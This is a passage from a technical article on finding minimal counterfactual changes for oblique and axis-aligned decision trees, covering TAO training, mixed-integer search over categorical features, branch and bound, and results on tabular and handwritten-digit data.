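Each pass of TAO goes from the leaves to the root. A leaf takes the most common label among the records that reach it. At an internal node, TAO holds the rest of the tree fixed and computes the label each arriving record would receive on the left and on the right. Suppose 100 past applicants reach a node. If 60 would get the correct label on either side and 10 would get a wrong label on either side, the node's test makes no difference to these 70. Of the other 30, suppose 18 get the correct label only on the left and 12 only on the right. Choosing the test is then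 an ordinary two-class problem of sending the 18 left and the 12 right with a single linear boundary. Nodes at the same depth never share a record, so TAO can update them all in parallel.

TAO can also add a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This sets many weights to zero and gives a *sparse* oblique tree, in which each test uses only a few features. Some tests end up with all their weights at zero, which makes them unnecessary, so TAO removes them at the end, along with any branch that no record reaches. Sparsity also helps a counterfactual search, because a feature with zero weight in every test on a path need not change unless the cost or a constraint links it to another feature.

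TAO stops at a local optimum, with no guarantee of how close the tree is to the best possible one. Finding the best linear boundary for the two-class problem at even one node is NP-hard, so TAO approximates it with a standard method such as logistic regression or a support vector machine. In theory, the training error never rises from one step to the next, but with an approximation this is guaranteed only if the program rejects any new test that does worse than the old one.

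TAO's improvement over CART can be large. On handwritten digits, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali started with an oblique CART tree with 410 tests and a test error of 11.03%. TAO reduced this to 230 tests and 5.66%, and a stronger penalty gave almost the same error with 37 tests. They also compared single TAO trees with three fast methods, two of which use forests of search trees, that classify a record by looking up similar training records.

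| Dataset | Test error, one TAO tree | Test error, best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 7.94% | 5.40% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 3.14% | 2.26% |
| Protein | 31.70% | 44.20% |
| Seismic | 27.81% | 30.80% |

Performing about as well as the three other methods is a good result for one small tree, and it also predicted faster than all three on every dataset. But those methods weren't standard random forests, so the results don't show that one oblique tree can replace a random forest.

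More recently, *Learning Optimal Oblique Decision Trees with (Max)SAT* (Avellaneda, 2025) searches for the best possible oblique tree, rather than a local optimum, by turning the task into a logic problem for a general solver. Each test can use at most two features. On a dataset that predicts body-size category from gender, height and weight, the best axis-aligned tree with two levels of tests classified 61.0% of the training records correctly, and the best oblique tree 90.6%. That dataset suits oblique tests unusually well, because height and weight matter in combination. On a wine dataset, the figures were much closer, at 96.6% and 99.4%. All these figures measure how well each type of tree can fit the training data, not how well it predicts new cases. Running time grew exponentially with depth, and on a dataset of 1,727 cars the method couldn't prove within three hours that a two-level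 tree was optimal.

*Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) reports accuracy on new data. On a Parkinson's disease dataset, an optimised oblique tree with two tests scored 89.74%, compared with 86.67% for a CART tree with three. An optimal axis-aligned tree with two levels scored only 82.56%, despite fitting the training data much better than CART did. The dataset has 195 records, so a few records account for these differences.

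Training is still difficult when there are many features. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) proves that its iterative method can reach a certain rate of convergence only if running time grows at least in proportion to the number of ways to choose the relevant features. With 1,000 features and three relevant ones per test, that is about 166 million combinations. Sparse oblique forests need less computation because they try a limited number of random sparse combinations and keep the best. *Vectorized Dynamic Histograms for Sparse Oblique Forests* (2026) reports that such tests are part of the top-ranked benchmark settings in Yggdrasil Decision Forests, Google's open-source library. Oblique tests are therefore in practical use, but most prominently in forests, where searching each tree separately isn't enough to find the smallest change.

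### Results on tabular data

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested their exact search on oblique trees trained with TAO. For each tabular dataset, they took 20 source instances from every class and searched at three levels of constraint, starting with none and then restricting progressively more features.

The paper gives the running time as a few milliseconds, but the Adult data took 570 to 810 milliseconds, probably because its many categorical features turn each leaf's problem into a mixed-integer program. Even that is fast enough for someone to add a constraint, look at the new answer and try again.

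The distances are labeled ℓ2, but the values appear to be squared. If so, taking the square root of these averages won't make them comparable with average ℓ2 distances reported elsewhere, because the square root of an average squared distance generally differs from the average distance.

The comparison method searched the stored data for the closest record in the target class. It can never beat the exact search, which covers every input that the tree puts in the target class and that meets the constraints, including any such stored records. On the Adult data, the comparison method did far worse. Once there were constraints, it also found no counterfactual for some sources, because the data may contain no target-class record that matches every fixed feature. An exact search fails only when no possible input in the target class meets the constraints.

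Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada later applied the search to Portuguese school grades. Their oblique tree sorted students into five grade bands and misclassified 57% of new students. For one failing student, the closest "excellent" input had one past failure instead of two, plans for higher education, and two parents who worked as teachers. The closest input in any band other than "fail" differed only in having one fewer past failure. The tree predicted that another student would pass if they went out a little less. These are the smallest changes that flip this tree's predictions, but its error rate is too high for them to be a sound basis for advising a student.

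### Regression trees and leaves that hold a model

A regression tree predicts a number instead of a class. If each leaf stores a single number, the search changes only in which leaves it targets. To raise the prediction by at least β, the search covers every leaf whose value is at least β above the current prediction. To bring the prediction into a range, it covers every leaf whose value is in that range.

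Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tried this on Boston-area house prices, using an oblique tree with 21 leaves. For a suburb with a predicted median price of about $14,700, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would raise the prediction by any amount. It changed almost every feature, including crime, air pollution and the number of pupils per teacher, as expected when minimizing ℓ2 distance with slanted boundaries. The smallest change that raised the predicted price to between $25,000 and $30,000 nearly doubled the average number of rooms per home. An ℓ1 search would probably have changed fewer features.

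Some trees store a small model in each leaf. In *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?* (2024), a leaf predicts k·x + h, a linear function of the features, and a constant leaf is the special case where k is zero. *ORCAID* (2026) uses such trees to explain systems that control machines, and each leaf has a separate linear model for every action the system can take. *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) proposes a Newton method for choosing the tests when training oblique regression trees.

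With a linear model in the leaf, a requirement such as k·x + h ≥ target is one more linear inequality, so each leaf's problem is still a linear or quadratic program. Suppose the subsidised lender sets the size of an approved loan at 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂), in units of $10,000. The applicant who moves from (4, 4) to (4, 3) would get $15,000. To get at least $20,000, they need x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2. The closest point is about (4.67, 2.67), at a distance of 1.49 instead of 1. The search can no longer discard a leaf because of its label, since a linear model may reach the target in only part of the leaf's region.

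A leaf can also hold a classifier. Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability, so requiring a probability of at least p means requiring a score of at least log(p/(1 − p)), which is a linear inequality. With a softmax over several classes, the leaf predicts the target class when that class's score is at least as high as each of the others, which gives one linear inequality per other class. Requiring a minimum probability for the target class then gives a convex constraint rather than a linear one, so the leaf's problem can still be solved exactly up to numerical precision.

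*Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (2023) describes a much faster method for these two classifiers on their own, using squared ℓ2 distance. It reduces the problem to one unknown for logistic regression and one per class for softmax, and it handles more than 100,000 features in under a second. But the paper leaves constraints on the answer to future work, and staying inside a leaf's region is such a constraint. In a tree, the method's answer is usable only if it falls in the leaf whose model produced it. Otherwise the search needs a general convex solver for that leaf.

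## Handling categorical features without rounding

Clamping and quadratic programming treat every feature as a number that can move by any amount. A categorical feature, such as a loan applicant's contract type, can only jump from one value to another. If a program codes "none", "temporary" and "permanent" as 1, 2 and 3, an answer of 2.4 has no meaning. With one-hot encoding, the three contract types instead become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A valid input must satisfy

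x_none, x_temporary, x_permanent ∈ {0, 1} and x_none + x_temporary + x_permanent = 1.

Training a tree doesn't require this constraint because it only reads the values of the 0/1 variables, so Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada let TAO treat them as ordinary numbers. A counterfactual search changes the values, so it has to enforce the constraint. The forest solver of Khouna and colleagues also enforces it.

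One-hot variables also make it easy to give every switch its own cost. A user could fill in a table like this one:

| From | To none | To temporary | To permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Temporary | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Permanent | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Each search uses only the table row for the source's own category. For an applicant with no contract, the cost is 5·x_temporary + 8·x_permanent. This is linear in the variables whatever numbers the table contains, so the costs needn't be symmetric or follow any notion of distance. Setting a category's variable to 0 forbids a switch to it. Parmentier and Vidal note that a cost can even be negative if the person would prefer the new category to their current one.

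### Axis-aligned trees

An axis-aligned tree tests one category at a time, for example whether the contract is permanent. A "yes" leaves only that category, and a "no" rules it out. Each leaf region therefore allows a set of categories for each categorical feature, just as it allows an interval for each numeric feature. This also holds for trees that send a whole set of categories down one branch.

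If the cost is a sum over the original features and no constraint links them, each categorical feature can be optimized separately. The program tries every allowed category and keeps the one with the lowest cost. For a leaf that excludes "none", the applicant with no contract should get a temporary one at a cost of 5, regardless of any changes to their income or debt.

Setting one 0/1 variable in a group to 1 forces the others in that group to 0, so the search has to treat them together. It can still handle each group separately. The Adult data has eight categorical features with 98 categories in total, which form about 27 million combinations, but trying each group separately takes at most 98 comparisons per leaf.

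For each categorical feature, the walk down the tree keeps the set of categories still allowed, and the feature's term in the running cost is the lowest cost of any category in that set. The set can only shrink on the way down, so the running cost never falls and the same rule for skipping branches still applies. If a set becomes empty, nothing below that node is reachable.

When a rule links two features, the program can't treat them separately. For example, someone who has never married can't be a husband or wife, so marital status and household relationship in the Adult data have to agree. The program can try all 42 pairs of categories for these two features and still treat the other features separately. Long chains of such rules can make the number of combinations grow quickly.

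### Oblique trees

An oblique test can add categories and numbers together. Suppose the subsidised lender relaxes its first test for people with permanent contracts. An applicant must now satisfy

x₁ − x₂ + x_permanent ≥ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10.

The contract type changes how much debt the applicant can have, so the program can't choose the two independently. Once the contract type is fixed, only numeric features remain. For the applicant at (4, 4), the closest point without a permanent contract is still (4, 3), at a squared distance of 1. With a permanent contract, it is (3.6, 3.2), at a squared distance of 0.8. The second point is closer overall only if changing the contract type adds less than 0.2 to the squared distance.

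Solving a separate program for each category is practical with one categorical feature, but could require 27 million programs per leaf with all the features in the Adult data. Instead, one can add the 0/1 variables to the leaf's linear or quadratic program, along with the one-hot constraint for each group. The result is a mixed-integer program, because some variables must be whole numbers while others can take any value. Rules between categories can be added as linear inequalities. For example, Parmentier and Vidal encode "if the first feature is in category 1 or 2, the second must be in category 3 or 4" by requiring the sum of the variables for categories 3 and 4 of the second feature to be at least the sum of those for categories 1 and 2 of the first.

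### How rounding fails

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tried letting the one-hot variables take fractional values, solving this easier problem, and rounding each group to its largest entry. The rounded input was sometimes far from optimal, and sometimes the tree didn't assign it to the target class.

Suppose an applicant with no contract is encoded as (1, 0, 0), and a leaf requires x_permanent to be at least 0.4. The closest fractional solution is (0.6, 0, 0.4), at a squared ℓ2 distance of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Its largest entry is "none", so rounding returns the source, which the lender has already refused. The only valid answer is "permanent", encoded as (0, 0, 1), at a squared distance of 2.

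Rounding can also give a valid answer with a higher cost than necessary. Suppose a test awards 6 points for a temporary contract and 10 for a permanent one, and the leaf requires at least 6. With the costs in the table, the best fractional solution is (0.4, 0, 0.6), which scores 6 points and costs 4.8. Rounding gives a permanent contract at a cost of 8, although a temporary contract would score the required 6 points at a cost of 5.

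Russell traces the fractions to the model's own condition. With the one-hot constraint alone, a single category is always an optimal solution, because the corners of the allowed set are the categories themselves and a linear cost always has a minimum at a corner. The model's condition cuts through this set and creates new corners, which can be fractional. In the contract example, the cut at 0.4 removes the corner for "none" and creates a new one partway along the edge between "none" and "permanent".

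In that example, a 0/1 variable that is at least 0.4 must equal 1, so the program can raise the threshold to 1 without losing any valid input. Good solvers make such changes automatically, but tests that mix many categories with numbers usually leave some fractional solutions.

### Branch and bound

Fractional solutions are still useful, because they give a lower bound on the true cost. Branch and bound uses these bounds to find the exact answer without trying every combination. According to Dey and Shah (2021), in *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem*, Land and Doig invented the procedure, and all the best mixed-integer solvers now rely on it. It has four steps:

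1. Relax the problem by letting every 0/1 variable take any value from 0 to 1, and solve the resulting linear or quadratic program.
2. Use the cost of that solution as a lower bound. Relaxing the problem only adds candidates, so no valid input can cost less.
3. If some variable has a fractional value, split the problem in two, with the variable fixed at 0 in one half and at 1 in the other. Relax and solve each half in turn.
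4. Discard a part if it has no solution, or if its bound is no lower than the cost of the best valid input found so far.

A part whose relaxed solution contains no fractions needs no more splitting. Its solution is a valid input and becomes the new best if it requires a smaller feature change than the previous best. When no parts remain, the best input found is optimal, as *Integrality Gaps for Random Integer Programs via Discrepancy* (2022) explains.

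In the points example, the first relaxation gives a bound of 4.8, with x_permanent at 0.6. Fixing x_permanent at 0 forces x_temporary to 1, which gives a valid answer with an objective value of 5. Fixing x_permanent at 1 gives 8, so the solver discards that half. Solving these three small programs proves that 5 is the minimum.

If the search has already found a counterfactual at distance 4 in another leaf, the lower bound of 4.8 rules out this leaf before any splitting. If the solver runs out of time, it still has its best answer and a lower bound. An answer at distance 5 with a lower bound of 4.8 is at most about 4% above the minimum.

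Parmentier and Vidal advise keeping the number of 0/1 variables small and the relaxed cost close to the true one, because tighter bounds rule out more of the search. The cost formula can affect these bounds. ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 assign the same cost to a full switch between categories, but a partial move from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.4) costs 0.8 under ℓ1 and only 0.32 under squared ℓ2. It makes sense, then, to use the linear form for categories even when squared ℓ2 measures changes to numerical features.

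### A leaf that hides a hard problem

An exact solution can be computed efficiently for axis-aligned trees with separable costs and constraints, and for oblique trees without categorical features. For oblique trees with categorical features, this is impossible in general unless P = NP, and a tree with only two tests is enough to show it. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write in the abstract of their 2021 paper that an exact solution "can be computed very efficiently", even with both continuous and categorical features, but they acknowledge later in the paper that mixed-integer problems are NP-hard in general.

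Let x₁, …, x_n be yes/no features, each equal to 0 or 1, and let a₁, …, a_n and S be positive whole numbers. The root tests whether

a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n ≥ S,

and the next node on the "yes" side tests whether

a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n ≤ S.

Only the leaf that passes both tests has the target label. An input reaches it exactly when the weights of its "yes" features add up to S. Deciding whether such an input exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is quick, so deciding whether the leaf is reachable is also NP-complete.

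With weights of 6, 10 and 14 and S = 15, the leaf is empty, because any sum of even numbers is even. Setting every feature to one half gives exactly 15, so the relaxation still has a solution and the solver must start splitting. With three features the solver finishes almost at once, but the number of combinations doubles with every feature added.

This result agrees with the survey by Artelt and colleagues, which lists both single linear tests and ordinary decision trees as easy cases. For one linear test on yes/no features, flipping the features with the largest gains first gives the fewest changes. This method fails for two opposing tests, because a flip that helps with one can break the other. With unequal penalties for changing features, even one test is hard, because finding the set of changes that gains enough points with the smallest total penalty is a version of the knapsack problem.

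In a trained tree, a leaf normally contains a training record, so it is reachable, but the smallest change that reaches it can still be hard to find. If the example also had a yes/no feature with weight S, and switching it to "yes" counted as a very large change, that switch alone would always reach the leaf. Finding out whether a smaller change would also reach it would still mean solving the subset-sum problem.

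The difficulty also depends on the size of the weights. If they are small whole numbers, a program can solve the two-test problem by listing every total that the first feature can produce, then adding the other features one at a time and updating the list. With 100 features and totals up to a million, this takes about 100 million steps, which is manageable. Hard cases with only two tests need weights with many digits. On a long path, the problem can be hard even with weights of 1 and −1. A test such as x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1 requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and deciding whether a long list of such requirements can all hold together is also NP-complete.

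### Why most real trees are easier

The Adult searches took less than a second each, partly because one-hot groups allow far fewer combinations than unrestricted variables. The eight groups have 27 million combinations, whereas 98 unrestricted 0/1 variables would have about 3 × 10²⁹. Fixing features reduces the number further. In the example of the 25-year-old machine operator, fixing race, native country and sex left about 66,000 combinations. Also fixing education, marital status and relationship left just 98, one for each pairing of seven types of employer with 14 occupations.

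Paths are also short. The oblique tree for the Adult data was 12 levels deep, so no path had more than 12 tests. Some theory suggests why this helps. *Branch-and-Bound Solves Random Binary IPs in Polytime* (2020) shows that for random 0/1 problems with a fixed number of constraints, branch and bound is likely to need only a polynomial number of parts. *On the Integrality Gap of Binary Integer Programs with Gaussian Data* (Borst, Dadush and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for random coefficients that, like the weights of an oblique test, can be positive or negative. In that setting, the gap between the relaxed and true optimum tends to shrink as the number of variables grows. These results are only suggestive here, because training doesn't choose weights at random and one-hot groups add further constraints.

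The third reason is that solvers have improved. Parmentier and Vidal cite an estimate that the computing effort needed to solve the same mixed-integer problems has fallen by a factor of about 10¹¹.

None of this helps when a leaf is so narrow that the relaxation gives almost no information. One example is the market split problem, which Cornuéjols and Dawande designed as a challenge for integer programming. The task is to find 0/1 values that satisfy several equations exactly, and each equation is equivalent to two opposing oblique tests. *Solving the Market Split Problem with Lattice Enumeration* (2025) notes that these problems seem difficult for conventional solvers even at fairly small sizes. *Intermediate integer programming representations using value disjunctions* explains that the relaxed cost stays at 0 until most of the variables are fixed, so the bounds discard almost nothing.

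*SailSearch* (2026) reports that CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, solved 40 of 156 such problems when given 24 hours for each. It solved none with 100 or more variables. The smallest problems of that size have 11 equations, so they correspond to a path of 22 tests on 100 yes/no features. The Adult data has about as many 0/1 variables, and its tree is more than half as deep. A specialised method that searches a lattice of whole-number solutions solved 130 to 133 of the 156, so the difficulty depends partly on the method.

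A tree trained on real data is unlikely to contain such a leaf, because few records would satisfy several exact equations. A hard leaf is more likely when there are hundreds of yes/no features, such as the answers to a long questionnaire, and the tests give most of them nonzero weights. User constraints can also create narrow regions, for example by requiring a set of choices to use up a budget exactly. Someone could also build a hard leaf on purpose to defeat the search.

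### Ordered categories and whole numbers

Education levels have an order, but the steps between them needn't be equal. Parmentier and Vidal represent such ordinal features with cumulative 0/1 variables. With the levels school, bachelor's, master's and doctorate, there is one variable for having at least a bachelor's degree, one for at least a master's and one for a doctorate. A master's degree is then (1, 1, 0). The constraint

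ω₁ ≥ ω₂ ≥ ω₃

rules out combinations such as (1, 0, 1), a doctorate without a master's. Each step can have its own cost, and fixing the variables that already equal 1 prevents anyone from losing a degree. If the tree was trained on level numbers from 1 to 4, the number it needs is 1 + ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃.

Some numeric features, such as the number of existing loans, must be whole numbers. In an axis-aligned tree, rounding is safe if the program rounds the ends of the leaf's interval inward before clamping. For example, an interval from 2.3 to 5.7 becomes 3 to 5. If the interval contains no whole number, the leaf is unreachable. The same method works for ordered categories, with levels in place of numbers.

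In an oblique tree, rounding the final answer fails for whole numbers too. Under the subsidised lender's original rule, minimising squared ℓ2 distance moves the applicant from (6, 4) to (5.2, 2.4). If income and debt could change only in steps of $10,000, rounding would give (5, 2), at a squared distance of 5. The lender approves that applicant, but it would also approve one at (6, 2), at a squared distance of only 4. Declaring the two features as integers in the mixed-integer program gives the right answer.

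### Encodings that allow impossible categories

An exact solver finds the closest input that its constraints allow, even if it couldn't describe a real person. Russell warns that one-hot encoding allows "nonsense states", such as every variable in a group being 1. Without the sum constraint, the solver would return (1, 0, 1) for the applicant with no contract, which means having both no contract and a permanent one. That input is at distance 1 from the original, while the valid answer is at distance 2.

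Statisticians often drop the variable for one category in each group. The contract type could have variables only for "temporary" and "permanent", with (0, 0) meaning "none". The variables must then sum to at most 1. This encoding also distorts the usual distances, because switching to or from the dropped category changes one variable while any other switch changes two. A table that assigns a distance to each switch avoids that problem. More compact codes also need constraints. Two 0/1 variables can encode three categories, but one of their four combinations has no meaning, and the program must exclude it.

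Features that mix numbers with codes are easy to overlook. In a credit dataset from FICO, which produces a widely used American credit score, one feature gives the number of months since a borrower's most recent missed payment. It can also be −7 (condition not met), −8 (no usable record) or −9 (no credit bureau record or no investigation). If the search treats the feature as an ordinary number, it can return −3 months, or count a change from −7 to −8 as a difference of one month.

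Russell splits such a feature into a number c, one 0/1 variable for each code, and another variable, d, which equals 1 when the feature holds an ordinary number. These 0/1 variables must sum to 1. If L and U are the limits of the number and F is a default value between them, the constraints are

c = F − l + u,
0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L)·d and 0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F)·d.

When d is 1, c can take any value from L to U. When d is 0, l and u must both be 0, so c stays at its default. The default must match the one used to train the tree, or the program must adjust the tests. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) uses the same construction and notes that it suits missing values, especially when the data records why a value is missing.

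## Searching high-dimensional inputs

A loan application may have twenty features, while even a small grey-scale image has hundreds, one per pixel. The number of features D affects an exact search less than one might expect, because a tree with more inputs doesn't necessarily have more leaves or longer paths.

### What grows with the number of features

The number of programs to solve depends only on how many leaves have the target label. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write that a single tree, particularly an oblique one, rarely has more than several hundred leaves. The depth of a leaf limits the number of inequalities in its program. The input dimension D determines the number of unknowns and the length of each weight vector.

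An oblique tree that is 9 levels deep and classifies 784-pixel images has at most 511 tests and 512 leaves. Computing the source's score at every test takes about 400,000 multiplications, which is trivial. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the number of multiplications, and adding another full level of tests roughly doubles the number of both multiplications and leaves.

Solving the program for each leaf is the bigger computational problem. The program has 784 unknowns but at most nine inequalities from the tree, and a solver that doesn't exploit this imbalance can take time cubic in the number of unknowns. Axis-aligned trees avoid the problem because the walk uses only features that appear in the tree's tests.

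### Nine unknowns instead of 784

With squared ℓ2 and no limits on the features, the program for an oblique leaf shrinks to one unknown per test. Let a_j = z_j w_j, which is the weight vector of test j with its sign chosen so that it points into the leaf region. Let r_j = −z_j (w_j·source + b_j) be the shortfall, the amount by which the source misses the test. (It is negative if the source passes with room to spare.) For a path with m tests, the problem is to

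minimise ½‖δ‖²,
subject to a_j·δ ≥ r_j for j = 1, …, m.

The factor of ½ only simplifies the algebra. Now give each test a multiplier μ_j ≥ 0 and define

L(δ, μ) = ½‖δ‖² − sum over j of μ_j (a_j·δ − r_j).

If δ passes every test, each bracket is zero or more, so L is at most ½‖δ‖². The minimum of L over all δ is therefore a lower bound on the cost of reaching the leaf, whatever the multipliers are. That minimum occurs where the gradient of L with respect to δ is zero, which gives

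δ = μ₁a₁ + … + μ_m a_m.

Putting this back into L leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, known as the dual:

maximise sum over j of r_j μ_j − ½ · sum over j and k of μ_j μ_k (a_j·a_k),
subject to μ_j ≥ 0 for every j.

For a convex quadratic program with a nonempty leaf region, the best lower bound equals the minimum. Solving for nine multipliers therefore gives the exact smallest change to the 784 pixels. This change is a non-negative combination of at most nine fixed patterns.

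D now affects only the dot products. A path of nine tests has 45 of them, including each vector's product with itself. They depend only on the tree, so a program can compute them once and update only the shortfalls for each new source.

The subsidised-loan leaf provides a check. For the applicant at (4, 4), the vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, −2), and the shortfalls are 1 and 2. The dual is to maximise

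μ₁ + 2μ₂ − ½(2μ₁² + 2μ₁μ₂ + 5μ₂²).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2μ₁ + μ₂ = 1 and μ₁ + 5μ₂ = 2, so both multipliers are ⅓. The change is again (0, −1), and the dual's value is ½, which is half the squared distance of 1. If the objective were the full squared distance, both multipliers would be ⅔ and the change would be the same.

Multipliers that aren't optimal still give a lower bound on the distance to a leaf. Setting μ₁ = ½ and μ₂ = 0 gives a value of ¼, which proves that the leaf is at least 0.707 away. A solver can discard a leaf as soon as this bound exceeds the distance to the best counterfactual found so far. If the leaf region is empty, the dual's value grows without limit, so the solver discards that leaf too.

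### At most nine changed pixels

A nine-test path has an ℓ1 optimum that changes at most nine pixels, by the corner argument for linear programs. A direct proof makes the effect of pixel limits easier to see. Suppose an optimal answer changes ten pixels. Keeping all nine scores constant imposes nine linear equations on the ten amounts of change, so we can adjust the ten pixels together without affecting any score.

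During this adjustment, the ℓ1 cost changes at a constant rate until some pixel returns to its source value. That rate must be zero, because otherwise adjusting in one of the two directions would lower the cost, and the answer was already optimal. The adjustment can therefore continue until one of the ten pixels returns to its source value, which leaves nine changed pixels at the same cost. Repeating the argument reduces any larger number of changed pixels to nine.

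The solver determines whether a program returns such an answer. The simplex method moves between corners of the feasible set, so it ends at an answer with at most nine changes. An interior-point method can stop at a weighted average of several optimal answers, which has the same objective value but changes more pixels.

### How pixel limits interfere

In a typical digit image, 0 stands for blank background and 1 for full ink, so every pixel must satisfy 0 ≤ x_d ≤ 1. These limits affect the search immediately because most pixels are background at exactly 0, and a combination of weight vectors will usually push many of them below 0.

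The limits add 1,568 inequalities to the original nine. If each gets its own multiplier, the dual has more unknowns than the problem it was supposed to simplify. One can instead give multipliers only to the tests and enforce the limits by clamping:

x_d = median(0, source_d + μ₁a₁_d + … + μ_m a_m_d, 1).

This brings back the nine unknowns, but the change is no longer a plain combination of weight vectors, and the dual is no longer a single quadratic function. The solver also has to go through all the pixels at each step instead of using precomputed dot products.

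The bound on changed pixels also fails when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. For example, if a path's only test requires the sum of all pixel values to rise by 10, changing one pixel is enough without limits, but a blank image needs at least ten changed pixels with them. The adjustment argument still works until a pixel reaches 0 or 1, so some optimal answer has at most one changed pixel per test strictly between the limits, though any number of others can end up at a limit.

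### The handwritten digits

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) tested their search on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the oblique tree was 9 levels deep. A search took about 40 milliseconds with ℓ2 and 550 to 580 milliseconds with ℓ1. The ℓ1 program needs extra variables for the absolute changes, which probably explains part of the difference. Both are fast enough to try several sets of constraints in one sitting.

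The mean distance to the optimal counterfactual was 0.63, compared with 53.50 to the nearest stored image in the target class. These must be squared distances, because two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can be at most √784 = 28 apart. The stored image is therefore about nine times as far away as the optimum in root-mean-square distance.

A cost of 0.63, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by 0.028, or about 7 of the 255 steps between black and white. Drawing a stroke of ten fully inked pixels on a blank background would have a cost of 10. The optimal images therefore look almost the same as their sources, with faint changes that don't form a new digit. A person still reads the original digit while the tree predicts another, which is why Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compare these images to the adversarial examples found for neural networks.

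They also tried constraints that control where and how the image may change:

- **Fixed pixels** keep their source values, and the dual still has one unknown per test.
- **Adding ink only** requires x_d ≥ source_d for every pixel. Turning a 3 into an 8 by hand takes a pen but no eraser.
- **Erasing ink only** requires x_d ≤ source_d. Blank pixels can't change at all, which removes most of the unknowns.

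With a one-way rule alone, the ℓ2 optimum is the same kind of combination as before, with every entry of the forbidden sign set to zero. The ℓ1 bound of one changed pixel per test still holds, because the adjustments used to prove it never move a pixel past its source value.

Their other approach was to change the cost, using a matrix Q that couples neighbouring pixels. One matrix of this kind gives the cost

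sum over pixels of δ_d² + sum over neighbouring pairs of (δ_d − δ_e)².

If four pixels each change by 0.25, the squared ℓ2 penalty is 0.25 wherever they are. With the coupling, the penalty is 0.75 if they form a two-by-two block and 1.25 if they are scattered, which favors connected patches. The dual remains small because the optimal change is the inverse of Q applied to the same combination of weight vectors. In effect, the inverse blurs each vector before the search combines them.

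Coupling makes the changes smoother, but the altered image may still not look like handwriting. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada acknowledge in their later work on forests that simple rules, such as keeping each pixel between 0 and 1, can't capture which images are realistic. The change itself may be more informative than the altered image. According to *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, the weight vectors of a tree trained on pixels show the strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 9, and the optimal change is built from such vectors.

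### Why such a small change is enough

Many tiny feature changes can add up to flip the outcome of an oblique test. In the earlier formulas for the distance to the far side of a test, the divisors for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ grow with every nonzero weight. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and the shortfall is 1, the distances are as follows.

| Features | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
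| 784 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.013 |

With 784 pixels, changing each one by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps is enough to cross a test's boundary. The ℓ1 distance doesn't fall as more pixels share the change, because the total stays the same. The change needed per pixel depends on the number of nonzero weights, so a sparse test with 20 of them behaves like a test on 20 features. A leaf can also be much further away than any one of its boundaries.

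Adding features can make the smallest change smaller, but it doesn't always. The table assumes that the shortfall stays at 1 as features are added, which may not be true. If the features vary independently, the typical score and the typical shortfall both grow in proportion to √D. The ℓ2 norm of the smallest change then stays roughly constant, while its ℓ∞ norm still falls. Copying every pixel into a b × b block, with its weight shared equally among the copies, leaves the shortfall and the ℓ∞ norm unchanged but multiplies the ℓ2 norm by b.

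Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, isolated the effect of input size on neural networks by shrinking the same photographs to four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks and measured the mean squared change per input value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change generally fell as resolution rose. For one network trained to resist attacks, it fell from 0.000242 to 0.0000432 on photographs of vegetable seeds.

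A colour image 400 pixels wide has 480,000 values, compared with 12,288 at the lowest resolution. Multiplying the mean squared change per value by these counts and taking the square root gives a total ℓ2 distance of about 1.7 at the lowest resolution and 4.6 at the highest. The total distance increased even though the individual changes became fainter. Anyone who compares counterfactual distances across image sizes needs to know whether a paper reports the mean or the total.

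Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also doubt that geometry alone explains the vulnerability. Some theorems show that nearby adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, but they assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space. Real image classes occupied such tiny volumes that the theoretical lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, and therefore uninformative.

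Trees with axis-aligned boundaries can also be easy to fool. On the axis-aligned digit tree from the comparison with Feature Tweaking, the mean optimal cost was 0.04, well below the oblique tree's 0.63. Each test in the axis-aligned tree uses a single pixel, so small changes to many pixels can't add up within a test. But that tree was 19 levels deep, and a tree that divides the space into more regions is more likely to have one with the target label close to the input.

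### Large inputs in attacks on forests

Attacks on forests are further evidence that D is a poor guide to running time. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features. One was the exact mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, which minimises ℓ∞. For XGBoost models, 10,000 searches took 20 minutes on the 784-pixel digits but 3.7 hours on a physics dataset with 33 features. For random forests, the searches hit a six-hour limit on six datasets, all with fewer features than the two image datasets, where they finished.

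The attacks keep changing the same features. On the digits and a dataset of web spam, fewer than 10% of the features were each changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. This is partly expected, since pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always blank and a forest gains little by testing them.

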